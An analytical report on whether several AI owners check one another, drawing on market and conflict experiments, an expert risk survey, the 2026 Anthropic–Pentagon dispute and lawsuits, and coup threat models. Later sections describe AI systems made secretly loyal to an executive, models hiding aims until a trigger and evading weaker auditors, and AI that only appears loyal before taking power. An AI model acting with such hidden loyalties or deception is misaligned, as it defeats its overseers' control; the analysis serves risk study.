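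A hypothetical market illustrates how firms have more to gain from breaking an agreement to limit output when there are more of them. If the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing, the most the firms can earn together is 2,500, by producing 50 units in total. Two firms sharing this equally would earn 1,250 each, and one that produced more than its share could raise its profit to about 1,406, a gain of 12.5%. Four firms would earn 625 each, and one that produced more than its share could earn about 977, a gain of 56%.

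Other experiments have mostly produced similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several of them, including one by Fonseca and colleagues in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. But much of this evidence comes from games in which the players, unlike executives at AI companies, couldn't talk to each other.

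These results are mildly encouraging about AI prices, because four or more developers selling similar models would probably find it hard to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. But there could be fewer separate rivals than there appear to be. If Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI acted as one group and Google, Amazon and Anthropic as another, the experiments with two firms would be a better guide.

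The results are much less informative about political influence. A firm that cuts its output to support the price gives up sales, so it is tempted to cheat. But a firm that lobbies for lower taxes on AI benefits from them, and may be willing to pay for the lobbying even if no other firm contributes.

Rogers and colleagues built their experiment partly to test the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that protection companies able to band together and punish an outlaw could use the same ability to run a cartel. For AI, the reverse is also a worry. Owners who can't agree to keep prices high may be equally unable to agree to punish one of their number, because whoever does the punishing bears the burden while everyone benefits. In the experiment, the elites used their cannons mainly to win peasants for themselves.

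### Theft without police

Owners of chips and weights also have to worry about rivals taking what they have. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, studied this with six people who could produce, steal and defend. They adapted a design from Powell and Wilson (2008), in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, an experiment on how much people manage to earn with no government and whether they would all agree to a contract against theft. (This is Benjamin Powell, not the author of the model of preventive war.)

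The six started with between 19 and 29 units of an asset, depending on their scores in a quiz. Each unit earned a small amount every second. A player could turn units into weapons or defences, but these earned nothing. An attacker with o offensive units succeeded against a target with d defensive units with probability

o/(o + d)

Smith and colleagues ran one version in which everyone acted alone and another in which players could form groups. Group members automatically pooled their defensive units and could lend one another offensive units. For example, if a player with 6 offensive units attacked a lone player with 4 defensive units, the attack would succeed 60% of the time. If the target belonged to a group of three with 4 defensive units each, the chance would fall to 33%. But if the attacker also borrowed 6 offensive units from each of two fellow group members, the chance would return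 to 60%, and a successful attack would take three units instead of one.

In the published version of their paper, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012) report that letting people form groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. This result is discouraging for distributed ownership because the players had many of the advantages that its supporters hope for. Their holdings were fairly similar and visible to everyone, and the software announced every attempted theft. They could rearm in ten seconds and discuss plans in a public chat room. But no one could make an agreement binding. Unlike the juntas that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, the groups also couldn't expel members, so they had no easy way to discipline a troublemaker.

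### Unequal strength and who proposes the deal

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, ran an experiment that varied how evenly matched the players were and how they bargained. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict* describes the simpler arrangement, in which players could accept or reject a division proposed from outside. Conflict was then equally likely whether or not their strengths were balanced. When players instead chose their own demands, conflict became more likely as their strengths became more unequal.

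Herbst and colleagues attribute the difference to players' uncertainty about each other's demands. Two equal companies dividing 100 customers have an obvious split, 50 each. If one company would win a fight 70% of the time, it might reasonably ask for 75 customers while the other asks for 35, and they fail to agree because their demands exceed the total by 10.

This finding supports the condition that rivals should be of similar strength, but it also suggests that a court or regulator could partly substitute for that condition. By proposing terms, it might stop inequality from adding to the risk of a fight. The finding doesn't mean that outside proposals make fights rare, and the players were free to reject them. People outside the bargaining also had no say in it.

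### What experts fear

Surveys can cover dangers too large to recreate in a laboratory. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

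One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which covered AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems. Experts rated each risk they knew about by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or global democratic collapse.

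Experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5 on average, just below the highest score of 3.49. They gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were (confidence interval about 12% to 25%), and an 11% chance with practical and affordable precautions. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

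These figures measure concern about concentration. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask whether five owners would be safer than one, and their definition covers a small group of rival companies as well as a monopoly. The panel was about equally worried about the opposite problem, competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to get ahead and release unsafe systems. It rated the severity of this risk at 3.49 and the chance of catastrophe at 16.6%. Anyone who cites the first result in favour of more competitors should probably cite the second too.

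Across the risks, the panel generally assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It assigned comparatively little to infrastructure providers, a category that includes data centre owners, although they can cut off a developer's computing power. The category also includes data suppliers, which may have lowered its rating. The responsibility ratings combined a duty to act, the ability to act and having helped cause the harm, so a high score for developers doesn't imply that experts trust them to restrain one another. The experts agreed that AI users, whom they considered among the least responsible, were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

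The probabilities deserve less weight than the rankings. Many of the experts volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, which may have attracted people who were already worried. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so the 18% average does not represent a consensus.

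### Small stakes, short sessions and students

The Delphi panel was at least thinking about real companies and enormous losses, while the students in Rogers and colleagues' experiment earned an average of $15.19 in sessions with 12 places and $9.21 in sessions with four, plus $7 for arriving on time. Small payments are enough to test the direction of an incentive's effect, and running the same game with more or fewer places gives much better evidence of cause than comparing Venice with England. But we can't infer from them what a chief executive would do if the prize were control of a government. An elite hit by a cannonball in the game was also back in action after five seconds, whereas an AI company might never recover from a successful attack.

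Behaviour can also change after a session would normally end. The elites with only one place each took about 4.5 cents per peasant in the first half of the 33-minute game and 7 cents in the second, so peasants' terms were getting worse as people learned to bargain. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether competition among firms fades over a much longer period. Earlier work had found that markets slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds after being very competitive for the first 25 to 50. Oechssler and colleagues found the same with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. This makes the contrast between two and four firms more credible, though 1,200 rounds of a fixed game are unlike several years in which companies and their products keep changing.

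Using students as subjects may also affect the results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews an experiment in which Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three when the players couldn't communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant among managers. Managers in a laboratory also make each decision alone, whereas at an AI company, an order to attack a rival or cut off a customer would have to get past lawyers, directors and engineers, some of whom might refuse or tell a regulator.

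## Disputes in which AI owners, courts and governments restrained one another

In February 2026 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, the government punished it, and OpenAI signed a deal with the department the same day. The dispute is a direct test of whether one owner's refusal can restrain a government that can buy from another.

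### What Anthropic refused

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the military always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department also engaged Google, OpenAI and xAI at about the same time. It therefore had alternatives before the dispute began.

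That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for a million people and use a model to read them all, though it could never employ enough analysts to do so.

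Anthropic could do little to enforce these limits. The department and its contractors ran the model, and Lin found that Anthropic could not see their prompts, change a model once they had deployed it, or shut it down. Anthropic could train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over, but after that it could rely only on the contract. Tern, the developer in the invented example, could at least read the interior ministry's requests.

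Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. By their account, which the government did not dispute, he told them that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" and that those vendors had never raised such concerns. He threatened to exclude Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

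On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting chips to Anthropic, since both supply the military. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer through the companies that rent it chips. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the agreement was worth.

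### What its rivals supplied

The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* describes the deal OpenAI reached hours after Trump's order. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. In return, it could build its own technical safeguards, keep its models on cloud networks and out of devices such as autonomous weapons, and place its engineers alongside government staff. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

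Accounts differ on how much OpenAI supplied of what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says that it, like Anthropic, rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Anthropic wanted a person involved before a weapon fires, whereas Altman's principle was "human responsibility for the use of force", which officials can assign afterwards. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's contract mostly "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* reports that legal experts also doubted OpenAI's limits would mean much unless the contract spelled them out.

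Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and the start-up Reflection agreed on 1 May to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Oracle soon joined them. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* says that several of the companies also ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of this shows whether the department used any model for those purposes, or had planned to.

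The department found another company to sign within hours, but took much longer to replace Claude. According to Valinsky, Claude had been the only model on the classified network, while TechSpot described it as one of a few. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have delayed some work by several months.

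One supplier's refusal restrains a government less when the government can turn to others. Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of refusing a particular request, whatever the others do. A government with one supplier would be refused 80% of the time. With four suppliers, all would refuse only 41% of the time, and with eight, 17%. But real suppliers influence one another. Shared professional standards could lead them all to refuse, while seeing a government punish the first company to refuse could persuade the others to comply.

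The government also kept seeking Anthropic's technology. On 4 March, the day after the department formally declared the company a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. Lin's order cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Anthropic still had some bargaining power because no rival could readily supply a similar model. If more companies had owned one, the government could have ignored Anthropic more easily.

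### What the courts decided

The department had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the law in question did not apply to Anthropic, as it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. For two years officials had praised Claude while it was under the same restrictions, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

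The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under this law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the cause of the exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges attributed it to the refused contract term and saw no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's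 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's order still prevents the wider boycott. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's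 Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling survives, any supplier that trains a model to refuse a lawful military task will risk exclusion.

Others in the industry gave Anthropic some help in court even as rival companies took its place. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity, and another from four technology trade associations. Ansell and Samuels would expect this kind of alliance, because a government that can punish one contractor without a hearing can do the same to the others.

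Even Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers, so her ruling protects a company from some kinds of punishment for refusing but doesn't stop the department from buying the same service elsewhere. It also doesn't protect Americans if a rival's model reads their location records. They would need a law that directly limits government surveillance, whoever supplies the model.

Anthropic's critics also have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, says the military faces uncertainty if a company it relies on reserves control over lawful uses. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" were trying to veto military decisions. A company that could veto an abusive surveillance programme might also veto a justified one, and voters could not remove its chief executive. Anthropic replied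 that it had never tried to approve particular operations, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both points weaken the charge that it wanted a veto, but by making the offer Anthropic also conceded that its refusal would not stop the department.

### Rivals in court

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, the owner of one AI company tried to restrain another through the courts. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages and Sam Altman's removal. He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, which had turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose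 as well as a duty to shareholders.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Musk could sue only over harm that came after those dates, and the jury found that any harm had come before them. Musk said that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023, and that he would appeal.

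A rival can be a useful plaintiff because it has the money and expertise to bring a difficult case, while most members of the public have no right to sue a charity for abandoning its mission. But a rival also gains if the case only damages its competitor. OpenAI's lawyer called Musk's suit against OpenAI "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk's own company would have benefited from a victory whether or not the public did.

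In May 2025, while Musk's lawsuit was under way, OpenAI changed its plans and announced that its non-profit would keep control of the business. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the restructuring. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but it reached a verdict only after the restructuring took effect, whereas the attorneys general could object beforehand.

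Musk's company xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets about data centres. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. xAI has appealed. Even a successful claim of this kind would protect only the AI owner that brought it.

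### Cutting off a customer

A model's owner can restrain a rival without going to court by cutting off access to the model. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end the AI coding tool Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. SpaceX owns a rival developer, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a competitor's product. Anthropic had similarly cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

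OpenAI's announcement did not undo SpaceX's purchase, and rival models limited the announcement's effect. Cursor has long let its users choose among several developers' models, and SpaceX has its own. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models would have to change tools or settle for another model. A decision like OpenAI's can protect a developer from a competitor that wants to train on its models' answers, or it can only make the competitor's product worse, but it does not protect anyone from misuse of AI in either case.

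A supplier could use the same power against a customer that was endangering the public. It has more reason to act against a customer that has become a competitor, because the sales it gives up would have helped a rival.

### Money in elections

Owners also oppose one another by funding political campaigns. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for frontier developers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour such rules.

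This rivalry may help voters. A candidate whom one group of owners attacks can get money from another, and both groups have to persuade voters. But the first group had at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave, and neither group has an obvious reason to fund a candidate who would tax AI companies heavily or break them up. An election victory would be weak evidence that the money worked, since candidates win and lose for many other reasons.

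### Oversight or collusion

If the department's eight new suppliers had all agreed to refuse mass surveillance, none of them could have undercut the others by allowing it. People who fear surveillance might have welcomed that agreement as oversight, while the department would have called it a boycott by a cartel. Agreements to develop AI more slowly can also be seen in either way.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with the aim and pledged that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though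 he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Suppose that Tern and its competitor Petrel agree to hold back their next models for three months. If the models are good at breaking into hospital networks, the hospitals get three months to repair their defences. If the models are merely cheaper to run, customers keep paying the old prices. Customers who spend $1 billion a month and would have saved a fifth of it lose $600 million over the three months, much of which the two companies keep. The companies have a reason to sign in both cases, so outsiders can't tell from their willingness to sign which case they are in.

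American courts are suspicious of such deals even when the companies have good motives. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend than one on how many models to release, because companies could pass the same tests and still compete.

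An agreement among AI companies is more likely to be oversight if the companies restrict a specific dangerous capability, let outsiders check the danger and publish the results, and end the restriction once someone has fixed the problem. It is more likely to be collusion if they restrict prices, hiring or total output, or set rules that a newcomer cannot afford to meet. An agreement could do some of both. For example, a costly security standard might prevent theft of model weights and also keep small companies out.

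Embedded evaluators raise less suspicion than a joint slowdown, because each company can admit them without agreeing with its rivals. They could also let owners and the public see inside private data centres. How much they help depends on who chooses and pays them and whether they can publish what they find. An evaluator who reports only to the company's management is little different from an employee. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can be dangerous for rivals to know one another's capabilities, so it may also be safer to publish a company's precautions than its progress.

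Disagreement among the owners limits both the benefit and the harm of a joint slowdown. If Meta stayed out, customers would still have another supplier. That would protect them from a cartel, but it would also let Meta sell whatever the others held back. Like the larger groups of firms in the market experiments, AI companies would be tempted to cheat on a slowdown, and an arrangement strong enough to stop them could also keep prices high.

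### The White House accord

A government can overcome that temptation by dealing with every owner at once. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from the department's work.

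The accord could strengthen the checks on owners. If all six companies keep their word, none has to fear that careful auditing will put it behind the others. A president also has more ways to put pressure on an AI company than a rival does, as Anthropic had just discovered. If auditors told the public or Congress about misconduct, people who own no AI would learn things they could not find out themselves.

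It could also weaken the checks on the government. Four of the six signatories (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, through its parent SpaceX) also supply AI to the Defense Department. Companies that want contracts, permits and a friendly overseer have reason to agree to the government's next request. The arrangement resembles the system of privileges that Carvalho predicted. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Because Clayton answers to the president, he might restrain a reckless company but is unlikely to help one that resists the president.

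Other parts of the government can still act independently. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Lin had ruled against the president a month earlier. The accord removes a check only to the extent that it makes companies refuse less. Since it creates no enforceable duties, its direct effect may be small in either direction.

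### The episodes compared

| Who tried to restrain whom | Lever | Did conduct change? | Did a rival supply what the owner refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the Defense Department | Refusing contract terms | The department kept its demand and changed suppliers | Largely; other suppliers accepted lawful use, some with stated limits |
| The government, Anthropic | Exclusion and a boycott | Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost defence work | Does not apply |
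| Courts, the government | Injunction and judicial review | The wider boycott stopped; exclusion from defence work continued | Does not apply |
| Musk, OpenAI | Lawsuit | No change ordered; OpenAI credited officials and civic leaders for its 2025 change of plan | Does not apply |
| OpenAI, SpaceX | Ending Cursor's access to its models | The purchase stood | Other developers' models were available |
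| AI owners, candidates and one another | Campaign money | Unclear | Each side had its own backers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, themselves | Pledges to admit evaluators | Companies made promises, which are weaker evidence than inspections | Meta did not back a general slowdown |
| The White House, six companies | Voluntary accord | Too early to tell | Does not apply |

These episodes are a poor guide to how often owners restrain one another. If companies settled most disagreements in private, the public would not hear about them, and restraint would look rarer than it is. A department that expected a refusal might also never make the request. Restraint could equally look more common than it is, because a company that agrees to everything a government wants gives neither side a reason to sue. For example, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle,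 2026) reported that the military had wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The public learned of this because The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the records.

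## Capabilities that one owner can use without others' consent

A unilateral capability is something an owner can do without any other party's consent or cooperation. The Defense Department had to negotiate with suppliers because it wanted models it didn't own, but an owner with its own chips and weights may not need anyone's permission. Rivals can deter such an act or retaliate for it, but they can't prevent it by refusing consent.

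Adding owners can even make the act more likely. If each of n owners has an independent chance q of doing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each owner independently has a 2% chance of misusing such a capability, the chance that at least one does is 2% with a single owner and nearly 10% with five. If the act required all five to agree, the chance would be practically zero. Five owners are as safe as one owner at 2% only if rivalry lowers each owner's chance to about 0.4%. Rivalry might have that effect, and a lone owner, with no rival to fear, could have a chance much higher than 2%. Rivals may also limit the damage.

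The problem remains even if every owner means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, whoever acts will tend to be the member who most overestimates the benefits.

### Powers that need many hands

Political power has usually needed large numbers of people, many of whom could refuse. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. Using a model to read 5,000 words of each person's messages a day would cost $8,000 a day in total, at an assumed price of 10 cents per million words. Somebody would still have to collect the messages, and a phone company could refuse to hand them over, but the surveillance would need far fewer people.

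Coups also depend on cooperation. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, discussed this with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a struggle over what soldiers expect. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side. A small faction can therefore win if the rest believe that everyone else has already accepted the new leader, even if most would prefer the old one. But the new rulers still need cooperation to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because of widespread discontent.

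| Power | Whose cooperation it needs | What compute and weights could replace |
|---|---|---|
| An army | Soldiers, officers and suppliers | Planners and analysts now; soldiers only if robots can fight in their place |
| Mass surveillance | Analysts and whoever holds the data | Most of the analysts |
| Propaganda | Writers, publishers and an audience | Most of the writers |
| Hacking | A small skilled team | Much of the team |
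| Building the next frontier model | Researchers, chip suppliers and power companies | A growing share of the researchers' work |

Hacking comes closest to needing only compute and weights, while an army is still a long way from it.

### How a few people could gain control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove the need for others' cooperation. It is about systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

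Control of frontier AI could first become concentrated in fewer projects. Rising costs may drive out smaller developers, AI that speeds up AI research may put one developer far ahead, or a government may merge projects for security reasons. A leader could then protect its position by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

Power could also become concentrated within a project. Developers are likely to restrict even their own staff's access to their most dangerous models, but a chief executive might demand an exemption, and a head of state might do the same, citing national security. As AI takes over the research, the company needs fewer researchers, who are best placed to notice misuse and object to it. A company that went from 3,000 researchers to a dozen executives would still be one owner, so the number of owners would not reflect the change.

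The remaining leaders would have a workforce that could be loyal to them alone. Forethought expects public pressure for AI systems to obey the law as well as their superiors, especially in the armed forces. But in a crisis, a government might rush to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The leader could still lose control, as Egypt's sultans lost power to their slave soldiers, the mamluks. Forethought thinks someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, then lose power to them.

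An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve a government while serving an executive at the company that built it. The executive could order the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could make their successors loyal in the same way. Some of these models might eventually help to build or run military systems. An outside auditor with weaker AI than the company's might not detect the hidden loyalty.

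The evidence for hidden loyalties is limited. Researchers have trained models that conceal their aims until they meet a trigger. But Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard for anyone to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing. It worries that both obstacles will shrink as AI improves and replaces those colleagues.

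### Why several projects help without being enough

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to prefer more than one project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Rivals have the technical skill and the motive to expose a competitor's misconduct. They compete for customers, so the rest of the world gets access to better AI and is less outmatched by the developers. A president has limited time, so several projects would probably stay more independent of the government than one would.

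A single project could have an independent board, outside inspectors and rules about access, but it could abandon these policies once it was powerful enough, whereas competitors would be harder to get rid of. *AI centralization and the one ring* likewise suggests that having several projects would ease much of the concern about one dominant project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI gets so far ahead that it decides what happens to the world, and would share its power only if it chose to.

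Having several AI projects may still not prevent a coup, because a coup doesn't require most of the armed forces. Davidson told Filan that secret control of 10% of a country's military AI could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's robots, each would supply twice that share. Dividing the supply would then help only if the other four-fifths stepped in, and systems designed to wait for clear legal orders might not.

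The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. If all five design their robots with the same company's AI, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every robot. And if all the robots openly obey the president, dividing production among several companies does not check the president's power.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has AI with these capabilities. Forethought acknowledges this but argues that safeguards must be ready before the capabilities are. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that a coup is likely. New weapons also require factories, materials and testing, which could slow a plot and make it easier to notice.

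People in the armed forces might also refuse to adopt obedient machines. Davidson regards American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution as a real obstacle to a coup today. But he thinks current law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president's instructions, and competition with a foreign power could rush the decision. His argument is plausible, though armed forces also have a practical reason to go slowly, since a robot that follows one person's orders too readily is dangerous if an enemy can forge those orders.

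Others worry more about having many projects, because each one is another place from which to steal weights and another competitor in a race that may reward carelessness. Forethought replies in its earlier note that a single project would attract more determined thieves, and that companies sometimes compete to look safer. It doesn't know how these effects balance out. Its best guess is that merging the projects would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very unclear.

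A president who feared an AI coup might use that fear to justify putting loyal allies in charge of the AI companies. Forethought hopes that powerful people will support common protections because none of them can be sure of winning. This argument is weakest for a leader who already expects to win.

### A private decision in a war

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows how much can depend on one owner, although it isn't an AI system. SpaceX began sending terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on them. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships, but Elon Musk refused. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

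Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered existing Starlink coverage near Crimea switched off in September 2022. Isaacson corrected this, accepting Musk's account that the service had not been active there. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance that same month. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In June 2023, the US Defense Department announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave a government more say over the service.

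A second satellite network of similar quality would have weakened Musk's hold over Ukraine, because the army could have switched providers, as Friedman's buyers can. But the second network's owner could also have decided to support the attack. If Musk was right that the attack risked a nuclear response, one willing owner would have been enough to create that danger for everyone.

### Who receives strong hacking skills

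AI developers already decide who gets certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because of its hacking capabilities. The company gave access to selected organisations, including the partners in its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

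AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same test in two of ten attempts (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). GPT-5.5 was generally available, as Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

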